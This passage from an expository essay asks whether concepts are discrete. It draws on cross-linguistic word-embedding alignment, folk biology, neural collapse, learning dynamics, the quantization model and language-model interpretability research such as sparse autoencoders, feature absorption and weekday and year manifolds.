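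Malt's result is compatible with that of Marti and colleagues, who found a lot of disagreement about similarity among people who all lived in one country. Malt compared groups, and group averages can match even if the individuals in each group disagree. For example, if half the people in each country judged penguins by ancestry and half by habitat, every country would have the same average.

### How well do translations match?

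*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages using word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears, in this case in Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.

To compare English "beautiful" with French "beau", for example, they took the 100 words closest to "beautiful" and recorded how close each one was. They then translated these words into French and measured how close the translations were to "beau". They correlated the two sets of figures, did the same from French to English, and averaged the two correlations to get the alignment of the two words. The alignment would be 1 if the words had exactly the same pattern of neighbours.

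| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned number, time and close-kinship words | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 each |

When Thompson and colleagues compared English words across two different collections of English text, the average alignment was only 0.53, so 0.37 for "dog" is fairly high. The low figures for "feather" and "branch" are more surprising. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between concreteness and alignment, though concrete words should align best if people everywhere had the same concepts of ordinary physical things and simply put labels on them. Languages aligned better if their speakers had similar cultures, lived near one another or spoke related languages, so the differences were not just noise.

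The best-aligned words belong to systems with a clear internal structure. "Five" has the same relation to "ten" in every language that counts in tens, and a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, are enough to organise the words for close relatives. These systems are also discrete, but people invented base-ten counting and the seven-day week, so words can align well without matching a division in nature.

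Alignment measures how people use words, which can differ even when they hold the same concepts. The Danish word for 60, *tres*, comes from "three times twenty", and irregular number words like it align slightly worse with other languages than the rest of the Danish numbers, even though they refer to the same numbers. People in two countries may also write about dogs in different contexts, as pets or as herders, and still agree about which animals are dogs. Human ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other had a correlation of only 0.33 with alignment.

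Later work also reached a different conclusion about concrete words. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis and colleagues (2023) studied Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. They found that concrete meanings vary less between languages than abstract ones, and that relations between words within a domain, such as animals, vary less than relations between domains. The second finding might partly explain the disagreement. Thompson and colleagues compared each word with its 100 nearest neighbours, but their domains contained only 48 meanings on average, so for most words many of the neighbours must have come from other domains.

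### Plants, animals and other kinds of thing

Living things provide the best evidence that people in different cultures find the same categories. Brent Berlin studied plant names among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico and found that many matched botanical species or genera. Scott Atran, who worked with the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, argued that people everywhere sort living things into ranked groups much as biologists do. The Tzeltal and the botanists had different goals and training, so their agreement is hard to explain unless the plants themselves form clusters.

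Everyday categories match scientific ones best for groups about as narrow as "oak" or "robin", and for organisms that are large, common or useful. People who can name dozens of trees may have only a few words for insects. Broader categories often differ from scientific ones. Trees are not a single biological group, since an oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow ordinary usage rather than botany. Tall woody plants have a lot in common whatever their ancestry, so "tree" could still be a natural abstraction, but shared descent doesn't separate trees from shrubs, and plants come in every height in between.

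Artefacts have no common ancestry to keep their properties together, and a manufacturer can always make something halfway between a bottle and a jar. People who speak the same language may disagree even about ordinary objects. Thompson and colleagues describe a picture of a clothes hanger that every Spanish speaker called *percha*. Only 77 per cent of English speakers called it a "hanger", and 33 per cent of Italian speakers used the most common Italian name, *appendino*. The disagreement may reflect a choice between synonyms more than a difference in concepts.

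People probably differ most over abstract words. In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, Wang and Bi (2021) used ratings and brain activity to compare how 20 adults understood 90 words, and found that individual differences increased with abstractness. A concept like "justice" may depend on human social instincts and a society's history, so someone with an unusual version has less in the outside world to check it against. But the pattern is not firm. Ke and De Deyne found no significant difference between concrete and abstract nouns, though 42 words may be too few to reveal one. And numbers are abstract but align better than almost anything else.

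### What should a model be compared with?

Because people differ, "the human concept" of a thing is a range of concepts, and a neural network could match some people's better than others'. If half the population judges penguins by ancestry and half by habitat, a network that copied the average would match nobody's judgments, and a network that copied one group perfectly would look wrong when compared with the average.

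Comparing a network with people is more informative when we also measure how much people differ from one another. This requires some care, because *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) points out that varied answers don't always come from varied concepts. Ten people with the same vague idea of a penguin may give different answers because each is unsure. The paper tested whether language models could stand in for a group of people with different concepts. None of the models showed as much diversity as people do, so a model may resemble one typical person fairly well and still be a poor guide to how much people disagree.

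## Does training a neural network produce separate category clusters?

Psychologists have to infer people's concepts from their answers, but researchers can measure a network's representations directly. Networks trained to sort images often form one tight cluster for each category, with empty space between clusters. These clusters are not conclusive evidence of separate concepts. The things in a cluster may really be alike, or training may have rewarded the network for representing them similarly whether or not they are.

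### Neural collapse

The last layer of an image classifier turns the network's representation of an image into a score for each class. Training usually continues after the network labels nearly all its training images correctly, because the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, also penalises low confidence. To study this late phase, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three types on seven standard sets of images. The representations of images in the same class converged towards their mean. These class means moved to equal distances from the overall average, with equal angles between them. In the end, the networks gave each image the label of the nearest class mean. Papyan and his co-authors call these changes neural collapse.

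The angles follow from the symmetry. With three classes, let **a**, **b** and **c** be arrows of length 1 from the overall average to the class means. Since the arrows average to zero, **a** + **b** + **c** = 0. Taking the dot product with **a** gives

1 + cos θ + cos θ = 0,

so cos θ is −1/2 and the angle between any two means is 120 degrees. The three classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. For C classes, the cosine is −1/(C − 1), which gives 109.5 degrees for four classes and just over 90 for a thousand.

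This perfect symmetry is a reason to doubt that the clusters reflect the structure of the world. One of the seven sets of images, CIFAR-10, includes cats, dogs and trucks. In a fully collapsed network, cats are as far from dogs as from trucks. If the clusters reflected the structure of the world, cats would presumably be closer to dogs.

### Collapse with arbitrary labels

A simplified model shows where the symmetry comes from. A large network can give a training image almost any representation, so we can treat each representation as a list of numbers that training sets freely, and work out which values give the lowest loss. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) do this in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, for classes of equal size and a standard loss that also penalises large weights and representations. If the representation has at least as many dimensions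 as there are classes, only collapsed solutions give the lowest loss. If it has more dimensions than there are classes, training also cannot get stuck in a worse arrangement.

This problem includes the labels but not the images, so its solution cannot depend on what the images show. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) illustrates this with a simulation of three classes with three examples each. Each example is a set of 15 adjustable numbers that don't represent anything. The numbers start at small random values, and ordinary training brings them close to the collapsed arrangement.

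Real networks behave similarly. Zhu and colleagues report that collapse persists when they train large networks on randomly generated labels. If someone sorted photographs into six classes by rolling a die, a large enough network could still learn to put each class in its own tight cluster. Neural collapse therefore can't be evidence that a category is natural.

Arbitrary labels may still affect the clusters. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) found that clusters become less tight when a network has to memorise wrongly labelled examples. They explain this with a model in which the network is limited in how it can represent images. A cluster's tightness might therefore indicate how well a category fits the images. But tightness also depends on incidental details of training, and so does the arrangement of the clusters. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*,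 Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) use a different loss and penalise the constants that the last layer adds to its scores. As this penalty increases, the class means move from the symmetrical arrangement described above to one with right angles. With three classes, the angle between means changes from 120 to 90 degrees, though the images and labels are the same.

New images provide a harder test, since a network cannot have memorised them. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on the training images does not carry over to new ones, and that in several settings more collapse in training goes with worse performance afterwards. Random labels would fail this test completely, because nothing in a new image predicts its label. But passing the test does not make a category natural, since a network could easily learn any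 cut-off between short and long sticks and then sort new sticks well.

### Stretching a continuous range around a boundary

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) examines what happens when a network has to divide a continuous range in two. Its main task amounts to reading two dials, each able to point in any direction. A dial counts as "on" if it points into one half of the circle and "off" otherwise, and the network must report whether exactly one dial is on. The directions are spread evenly, so the data contain no clusters.

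The researchers measured how far the network's internal representation moved when a dial turned slightly. In the trained network, a small turn near the boundary between "on" and "off" moved the representation a long way, while the same turn far from the boundary hardly moved it. Training had stretched the representation space around the boundary and compressed the rest, which resembles categorical perception in people.

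A single unit can produce this effect. Suppose its activation is tanh(3 sin θ), where θ is the dial's angle from the boundary and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Turning the dial from −5 to 5 degrees changes the activation by 0.51, but turning it from 40 to 50 degrees changes it by 0.02. For about two thirds of all directions, the activation is within 0.1 of either −1 or 1, so evenly spread inputs produce activations in two clumps, with few in between.

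The position of the boundary is arbitrary. Brandon and colleagues show that rotating the boundary by some angle rotates the best input weights by the same angle. A network can therefore learn any of a continuous series of "on" concepts equally easily, and each would produce equally convincing clusters.

When the dial readings in training contained random errors, the network's answers changed more gradually near the boundary, closely matching the true probability that each answer was right. Networks can also give the same answers without having the same internal clusters. A two-layer network divided each dial into "on" and "off" before combining them, while a single-layer network did both at once. Their internal geometry differed, but their accuracy was similar. These were very small networks on artificial tasks, so they show only that clusters can arise in this way, and larger networks may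 behave differently.

### Language models and training without labels

Training a language model is a form of classification, even though nobody gives it a list of categories to learn. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and each possible token acts as a class. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) tested for neural collapse in 230 small models trained on simple children's stories, the largest with 205 million parameters. The stories contained 29,233 different tokens, but the models' representations had at most 1,024 dimensions. Perfectly equal angles for C classes require at least C − 1 dimensions, so they were impossible in these models.

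The text also made complete collapse impossible because identical contexts belonged to different classes. More than half of the stories begin "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma. A model gives identical contexts the same representation, so it cannot separate them by class.

Even so, larger and longer-trained models moved partway towards collapse. Their representations of contexts followed by the same token, which form a class, became more alike relative to the distance between classes, and the class means spread out more evenly. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, those that behaved more like a nearest-mean classifier tended to predict new text better. Wu and Papyan did not test models of the size now in common use.

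Each of these clusters is a group of contexts followed by the same token, which is very different from a concept. "Big" and "large" are different tokens with nearly the same meaning, and collapse would push their contexts apart. The departures from symmetry may be more informative. As the models grew, the average overlap between classes fell, but the remaining overlap became more uneven, possibly because some pairs of tokens stayed close. Wu and Papyan suggest that such pairs could reveal which words are related or interchangeable.

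Other networks learn from images without any labels. One common method, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured, while keeping different pictures apart. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) claims that this comes close to training with labels. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a directional form of collapse to explain how such networks can learn a new category from a few labelled examples. Clusters that form without labels are better evidence of natural categories, because nobody specified which pictures belong together. The choice of alterations still affects the clusters, since a network that learns to ignore recolouring is less likely to separate ripe tomatoes from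 green ones.

### Stages in learning about plants and animals

To find clusters that come from the data, we need a task without category labels. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that learns to predict the properties of things, such as whether a canary can fly. The network is deep and linear, meaning it multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another. A single table could compute the same function, but a network with two tables learns it very differently.

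Take four things: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly extended version of an example from Saxe and his co-authors, all four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. A standard mathematical method, singular value decomposition, splits this table of facts into separate patterns and gives each a strength *s*, which is greater for patterns that account for more of the table. The network learns each pattern along its own S-shaped curve,

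a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a(t) is how much of the pattern it has learned by time t, a₀ is the small amount it starts with, and τ sets the overall speed. The time needed is roughly (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so stronger patterns come first.

The table applies this formula to the example, with a₀ at one millionth and time in units of τ.

| Pattern | Strength | Half learned at | Time from 10% to 90% |
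|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Oak versus rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

At time 5.3, the network has almost completely learned to separate animals from plants but has barely begun to separate the two animals, a canary and a salmon. On a scale where 1 means "flies" and 0 means "does not fly", it gives the canary 0.51 and the salmon 0.48. The error about the salmon disappears once the network learns to tell the two animals apart. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to those of children, who sometimes claim that worms have bones, and note that children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

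The data determine the order in which the network learns patterns, but the sudden transitions come from the network's depth. With only one layer of weights, each pattern that starts from zero follows the curve s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so the network has learned half of every pattern by time 0.69τ, without stages. The transitions don't require clusters, because Brandon and colleagues derive the same kind of S-shaped curve for a linear network that reads their continuous dials.

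Saxe and colleagues provide better evidence for separate categories with a result about which categories a network can learn at all. They hide a category in random data by making some features more common in one group of items. Let N_o and N_f be the total numbers of items and features, and let K_o and K_f be the numbers that belong to the category. A feature of the category occurs in its members with probability p, and features occur elsewhere with probability q. The coherence of the category is

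(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

If the coherence is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. For example, if p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the first factor is 1. With 1,000 items and 1,600 features in total, a category of 40 items and 40 features then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 35 of each, the coherence is 0.97, and the network cannot distinguish the category from noise.

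This gives a precise sense in which a network has a concept or lacks it, and the network can find the category without labels. But the quality of the concept rises continuously from the threshold, as it did when the range of sticks first split into "short" and "long". Typicality is also continuous, because the network places each item along an axis from typical birds to typical fish, and an animal with some properties of each could fall in between. The theorem also concerns categories that do not overlap, so it assumes some of the separation we hoped to explain.

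### Do networks learn skills in discrete units?

Large networks seem to improve smoothly on average as they grow, though particular abilities can appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain both facts by supposing that knowledge comes in indivisible units, or quanta, which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. If the probability of needing the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss that a network could still remove after learning n quanta is roughly proportional to n^−α, so many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve.

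The first test of the idea used an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. Because the subtasks were separate by design, this result shows only that the explanation can work for data that is already divided into separate parts.

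The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the hypothesis predicts. More often, it fell at several sizes, which they attribute to predictions that need several quanta. But if enough quanta can contribute to one prediction, almost any smooth curve fits the hypothesis.

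Michaud and colleagues also looked for the quanta in the smallest Pythia model. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well, they calculated how changing each weight would affect the loss on that token, then grouped tokens with similar results. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes declined with an exponent of −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Someone also has to choose the number of groups, so, like the clusters of people who judged penguins, the groups could be segments of a continuum. They call the assumption of "an underlying discreteness to *everything* that models learn" probably their riskiest, and admit that a smooth process might explain the data more simply.

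Later work has tested parts of the theory while mostly keeping the idea of discrete skills. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model predicts well how loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. If α is 0.4, for example, the quanta model predicts an exponent of 0.4 for network size and 0.29 for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which the two exponents are equal. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to derive a formula for training with limited text, but assumes that they are discrete without testing this.

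In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up internal features that had little visible effect, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A jump in performance can therefore hide a gradual change inside the network. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the units found by such methods often do not correspond to skills that people can interpret, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent even though some build on others. Units that people cannot recognise may be discrete and still not be concepts that people share.

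## Are the concepts inside language models separate features or continuous shapes?

Michaud and colleagues looked for discrete units in what a language model learns. Other researchers look for them in the trained model by splitting its representations into parts that each stand for one property. If every sensible method produced the same list of parts, that would be strong evidence that a model's concepts are separate. So far the list has changed with the method, and some concepts seem to form smooth curves instead of separate items.

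### Concepts as directions

The search for a list began with the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide into two claims. One is that a language model represents each property along a single direction in its representation space. The other is that the whole representation is a sum of a few such directions:

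x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here x is the representation, each v is the direction for one property, and each f is the strength of that property. For any input, most of the strengths are zero. In a sentence about a poodle, for example, the strengths for "dog" and "curly hair" might be large and the strength for "volcano" zero. A direction that represents a property is called a feature.

A model can have many more features than its representation has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This is possible because features interfere with each other very little if their directions are nearly at right angles. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, represents each token with 4,096 numbers. In a space that large, two random directions are almost always within three degrees of a right angle, so there is room for far more than 4,096 features.

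Early evidence favoured the hypothesis. Word embeddings had directions for differences in meaning, such as the difference between "king" and "queen". Later studies of language models found directions for whether a statement is true, for a place's latitude and for a person's year of birth.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers could find those directions because they already knew which properties to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told what they are. It learns a dictionary of directions from a large number of a model's representations. An encoder multiplies a representation x by a table of weights W and sets any negative results to zero, which gives a list z with one activation for each dictionary entry. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its activation and adds up the results. If D is the table of directions, training looks for the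 W and D that minimise

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

over many representations. The term on the left is the error in rebuilding x. R(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, for example by adding up the activations, and λ sets how heavily this counts. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of entries to be active at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and some of these used only 64 entries at a time.

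In 2023, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. used sparse autoencoders to split language models' representations into features, many of which people could interpret. Some researchers began to hope for a *canonical* set of features, meaning a unique and complete list whose items cannot be broken down further. Such a list would be almost exactly what claim 1b predicts.

### Splitting and absorption

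The list depends on the size of the dictionary. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, one entry often becomes several narrower ones, as "dog" might become "poodle" and "terrier". This is called feature splitting, and it resembles the way clusters of sticks split when a mind has more memory. Splitting alone only slightly weakens claim 1b, since Wentworth allows for finer concepts. The true list could contain both "dog" and "poodle", and a small dictionary might only have room for "dog".

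Feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) analyse in *A is for Absorption*, is harder to reconcile with a fixed list. Suppose a model has one feature for "dog" and another for "poodle", at right angles, and every poodle activates both with a strength of 1. An accurate dictionary would use two entries for a poodle, with a total activation of 2. But training can lower the penalty by mixing a fraction δ of the "dog" direction into the "poodle" entry, so that the "dog" entry responds less to poodles. If every entry's direction has length 1, the total activation for a poodle is

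1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

This falls from 2 when δ is 0 to 1.62 when δ is 0.5 and 1.41 when δ is 1, and the dictionary rebuilds the representation perfectly throughout. When δ reaches 1, the entry that seemed to mean "dog" responds to every dog except poodles. Chanin and colleagues prove that training favours this kind of absorption whenever a narrower feature occurs only alongside a broader one.

There is therefore a continuous range of dictionaries between "dog" and "dog, but not poodle", and all fit the model equally well. But the argument assumes that the model has two separate features. A model could have a definite list of concepts even if sparse autoencoders distort it.

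Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a canonical list of features, meaning that it is complete and its entries cannot be broken down further. They moved entries between larger and smaller dictionaries and found that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that many entries were combinations of entries from a smaller dictionary. An entry for poodles, for instance, might be a sum of entries for dogs and for curly hair. The team suggests that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose whichever dictionary size suits the task.

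### Categories as polytopes

Park and colleagues kept the idea of directions but added more structure. They first studied pairs of opposites, such as male and female, each of which corresponds to a direction, and then concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes their result that a model represents a concept of the second kind as an arrow with a fixed length as well as a direction. A category with several members then corresponds to a shape, called a polytope, whose corners are the tips of its members' arrows. The polytope is usually a simplex, the simplest kind. With four members, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, the simplex is a tetrahedron.

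A fixed length fits the idea that a model either represents a property or does not. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Park and colleagues also argue that a model represents the levels of a hierarchy in directions at right angles to each other. Changing "bird" to "mammal" would then not affect how strongly the model represents "animal", so a model could keep broad and narrow concepts separate.

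The tetrahedral shape is weak evidence, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and four random points in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never do. Random directions in such a space are also nearly at right angles. The fixed length is more informative, because random arrows would not have it. It is also unclear whether the corners come from the world or from the words the model has to predict, as with the simplex that neural collapse produces.

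### The circle of weekdays

Engels and colleagues challenged the claim that every feature is a single direction. They call a multidimensional feature *reducible* if a rotation can split it into parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like dog breeds. Under this definition, a category in the form of a simplex reduces to separate features.

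A circle is not reducible in either way. If we number the days of the week from 0 to 6, day α sits at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

The two coordinates depend on each other, because when one is 1 the other must be 0. They are not mutually exclusive, though, since both are nonzero for most days.

To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group represented. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found that weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Out of 1,000 groups, the weekday group ranked 9th on a combined score for irreducibility, the year group 15th and the month group 28th.

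They then tested whether models use the circles. One task was to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B, another open model, got 31 of 49 problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. When the researchers moved the model's internal point from one day's position to another's and replaced the rest of the representation with an average, the answer shifted towards the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire representation. A circle is convenient for this task because moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day.

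GPT-2 had the circles too but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic. Engels and colleagues also found few other irreducible features that they could interpret. They did not know whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

### One shape in many pieces

Bhalla and colleagues argue that continuous shapes are common. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that varied in one respect, such as a temperature, a person's age or a colour, and plotted the representations from layer 19, a little past the middle of the model. Temperatures and ages formed lines, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-like surface. Within each shape, nearby points had similar meanings. Researchers usually call such a shape a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues say they use the word partly by convention and partly in the hope that it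 is accurate, since nobody has shown that real representations meet the strict mathematical definition.

To analyse these shapes, they replaced the sum of directions with an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), for i in S.

S is the small set of concepts active for a given input, out of m concepts. Each mᵢ is a position on the manifold for concept i, such as "Wednesday" on the circle of days. The function fᵢ maps that position to a vector in representation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

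A dictionary could represent a manifold in several ways:

- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of entries covers the whole manifold. A circle lies in a plane, so two entries are enough, and both are active for every day.
- *Shattering*: each entry covers one stretch of the manifold, and hardly any two are active together. One entry might respond to Monday and another to Tuesday.
- *Dilution*: many overlapping entries are active at each position, and no small group accounts for the whole.

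Bhalla and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and built each data point by adding up points from four of them. They then trained dictionaries of 512 entries, allowing between 3 and 25 entries to be active at once. Dictionaries captured the manifolds best when the limit was about four. Lower limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution, so the apparent list of features depended on a setting the researchers chose.

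For Llama, they trained five types of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text and analysed those that explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in the representations. None captured the manifolds compactly. The fit kept improving as entries were added well beyond the number that a manifold's dimensions required, which is a sign of dilution. On the manifold of years, some entries responded to a particular final digit and so activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Anyone inspecting these entries one at a time could easily miss that they all belonged to one concept.

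They also steered the model by gradually moving its representation from the average for one day to the average for the next. When they steered from Wednesday to Thursday and asked the model what day it was, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly. Steering along the temperature line changed the model's descriptions step by step from "freezing" towards "burning".

### Finding the pieces that belong together

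If a dictionary has cut a manifold into pieces, researchers need a way to put them back together. Similar direction is a poor guide, since two entries can cover neighbouring parts of a manifold while pointing in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which entries are active together. They recorded each entry as sᵢ = 1 if it was active and −1 if it was not, then fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, in which the probability of a whole pattern is proportional to

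exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two entries tend to be active together, beyond what the other entries explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Entries with a strong link of either sign go into the same group.

They tested this on nine entries, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three concepts most cleanly, while similarity of direction did not separate them cleanly. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without any labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the amount of measurement error in scientific text.

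These groups do not have to be continuous. "Poodle" and "terrier" exclude each other just as "Monday" and "Tuesday" do, so a list of separate alternatives could produce the same negative links as a circle that has been broken into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues also call the method unreliable, because many entries respond to a mixture of things, and describe it as a workaround until someone designs a tool for finding manifolds directly.

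### Seven points or one circle?

A model may not use the space between seven points even if a smooth curve passes through them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested this for weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, and concluded that the seven days behave more like separate states than like positions on a continuous ring.

Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 2, early enough for the rest of the model to process the change. The output barely changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother result. They argue that late steering explains the smooth result in an earlier study by Wurgaft and colleagues. Late steering may also explain the smooth result at layer 19, though Gupta and colleagues mainly compared layers 2 and 28.

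They also looked for anything the gaps between days might represent, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifted the representation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern, but stating a time moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring. Neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, so if the ring were a continuous record of time, late on Monday night should be more than 20 degrees from Monday's centre. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the representation about as much as stating a time did.

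Steering halfway to the next day changed Llama's guess about the hour of an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed the guess by one to two hours, so Llama does represent the time of day, but somewhere other than the ring.

Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day also left the gaps between days on the ring empty. As sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" expressed more doubt, the representation moved from Monday's position towards the centre of the ring rather than around it to Tuesday's.

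In nearly 33,000 short passages from the web, the representations of each day were scattered so widely that they seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six and found that all seven representations shifted together from passage to passage. After they subtracted this shared shift, the days formed seven distinct clusters, and the scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

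This is good evidence that instances cluster around the seven days. But there are only seven days, and ordinary text never mentions a day between Monday and Tuesday. The names themselves also contribute to the staircase, since removing the weekday words from the measured output weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet fully understand why some regions of a model's representation space are less sensitive than others, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

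### Quantities that really are continuous

Years, places and averages vary continuously, so we would expect their representations to be continuous if any are. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) presents a method for finding the shape of a concept that the researcher has already chosen. An ordinary linear probe finds one direction that predicts, say, the year a song came out. Modell's probe finds every function of the year that a linear readout can predict well, then identifies the directions in which the model stores those functions. Together, the functions and directions give the shape of the whole manifold.

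Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The release years formed a curve. To test whether the model uses this curve, he pushed the representation of a title towards different years on it and recorded how the model completed a prompt about the release date. This sometimes moved the answer to within two years of the target, but only when he made the change no later than about the middle layers of the model.

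The curve of years also contains something like categories. Modell applied a rotation that favours simple features and found features that roughly separate the decades. A similar test on 17,381 places in the United States produced features that pick out many of the states. Decades come from counting in base ten, and some state borders follow no physical feature. A model can therefore learn categories within a continuous range even where the world has no gap, probably because people write about decades and states so often.

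Language models also represent numbers as continuous shapes. Bhalla and colleagues cite a study of how a language model counts (Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a line with two ends, unlike the circle of days. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and found that the model's estimate of their average lay along a smooth, bent line. Combining the directions that identify averages of 300 and 400 gave a good direction for 350, with no further training. When the researchers steered the model in a straight line from 300 to 700, its predictions at the halfway point were spread too widely. Steering along the bent line kept them close to a bell curve around 500.

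Sarfati and colleagues contrast this with categories such as cats, dogs, horses and raccoons. They would not expect combining the directions for two of these animals to produce a useful direction for something in between, because there is no conceptual continuity between the animals. They did not test this prediction, but the contrast suggests a way to distinguish separate categories from points along a continuous quantity.

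### Is there a definite list of shapes?

A list of concepts can be discrete even if one concept on it, such as temperature, is a continuous manifold. "Day of the week" could be one item on the list even if the weekdays did form an unbroken ring. The discovery of manifolds therefore doesn't refute claim 1b, though the items on the list would be shapes instead of directions.

The mixture formula assumes such a list, so it is not evidence for one. It adds up a finite number of manifolds, as does Modell's version, which has an extra term for everything else. Bhalla and colleagues say they are not claiming that networks satisfy the formula. They chose it because it let them define their terms and measures exactly.

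The formula also doesn't determine how to divide a representation into concepts. If a model adds a position on the circle of days to a position on a line for the time of day, we can count two manifolds or one cylindrical manifold for the concept "moment in the week", because the sum is the same either way.

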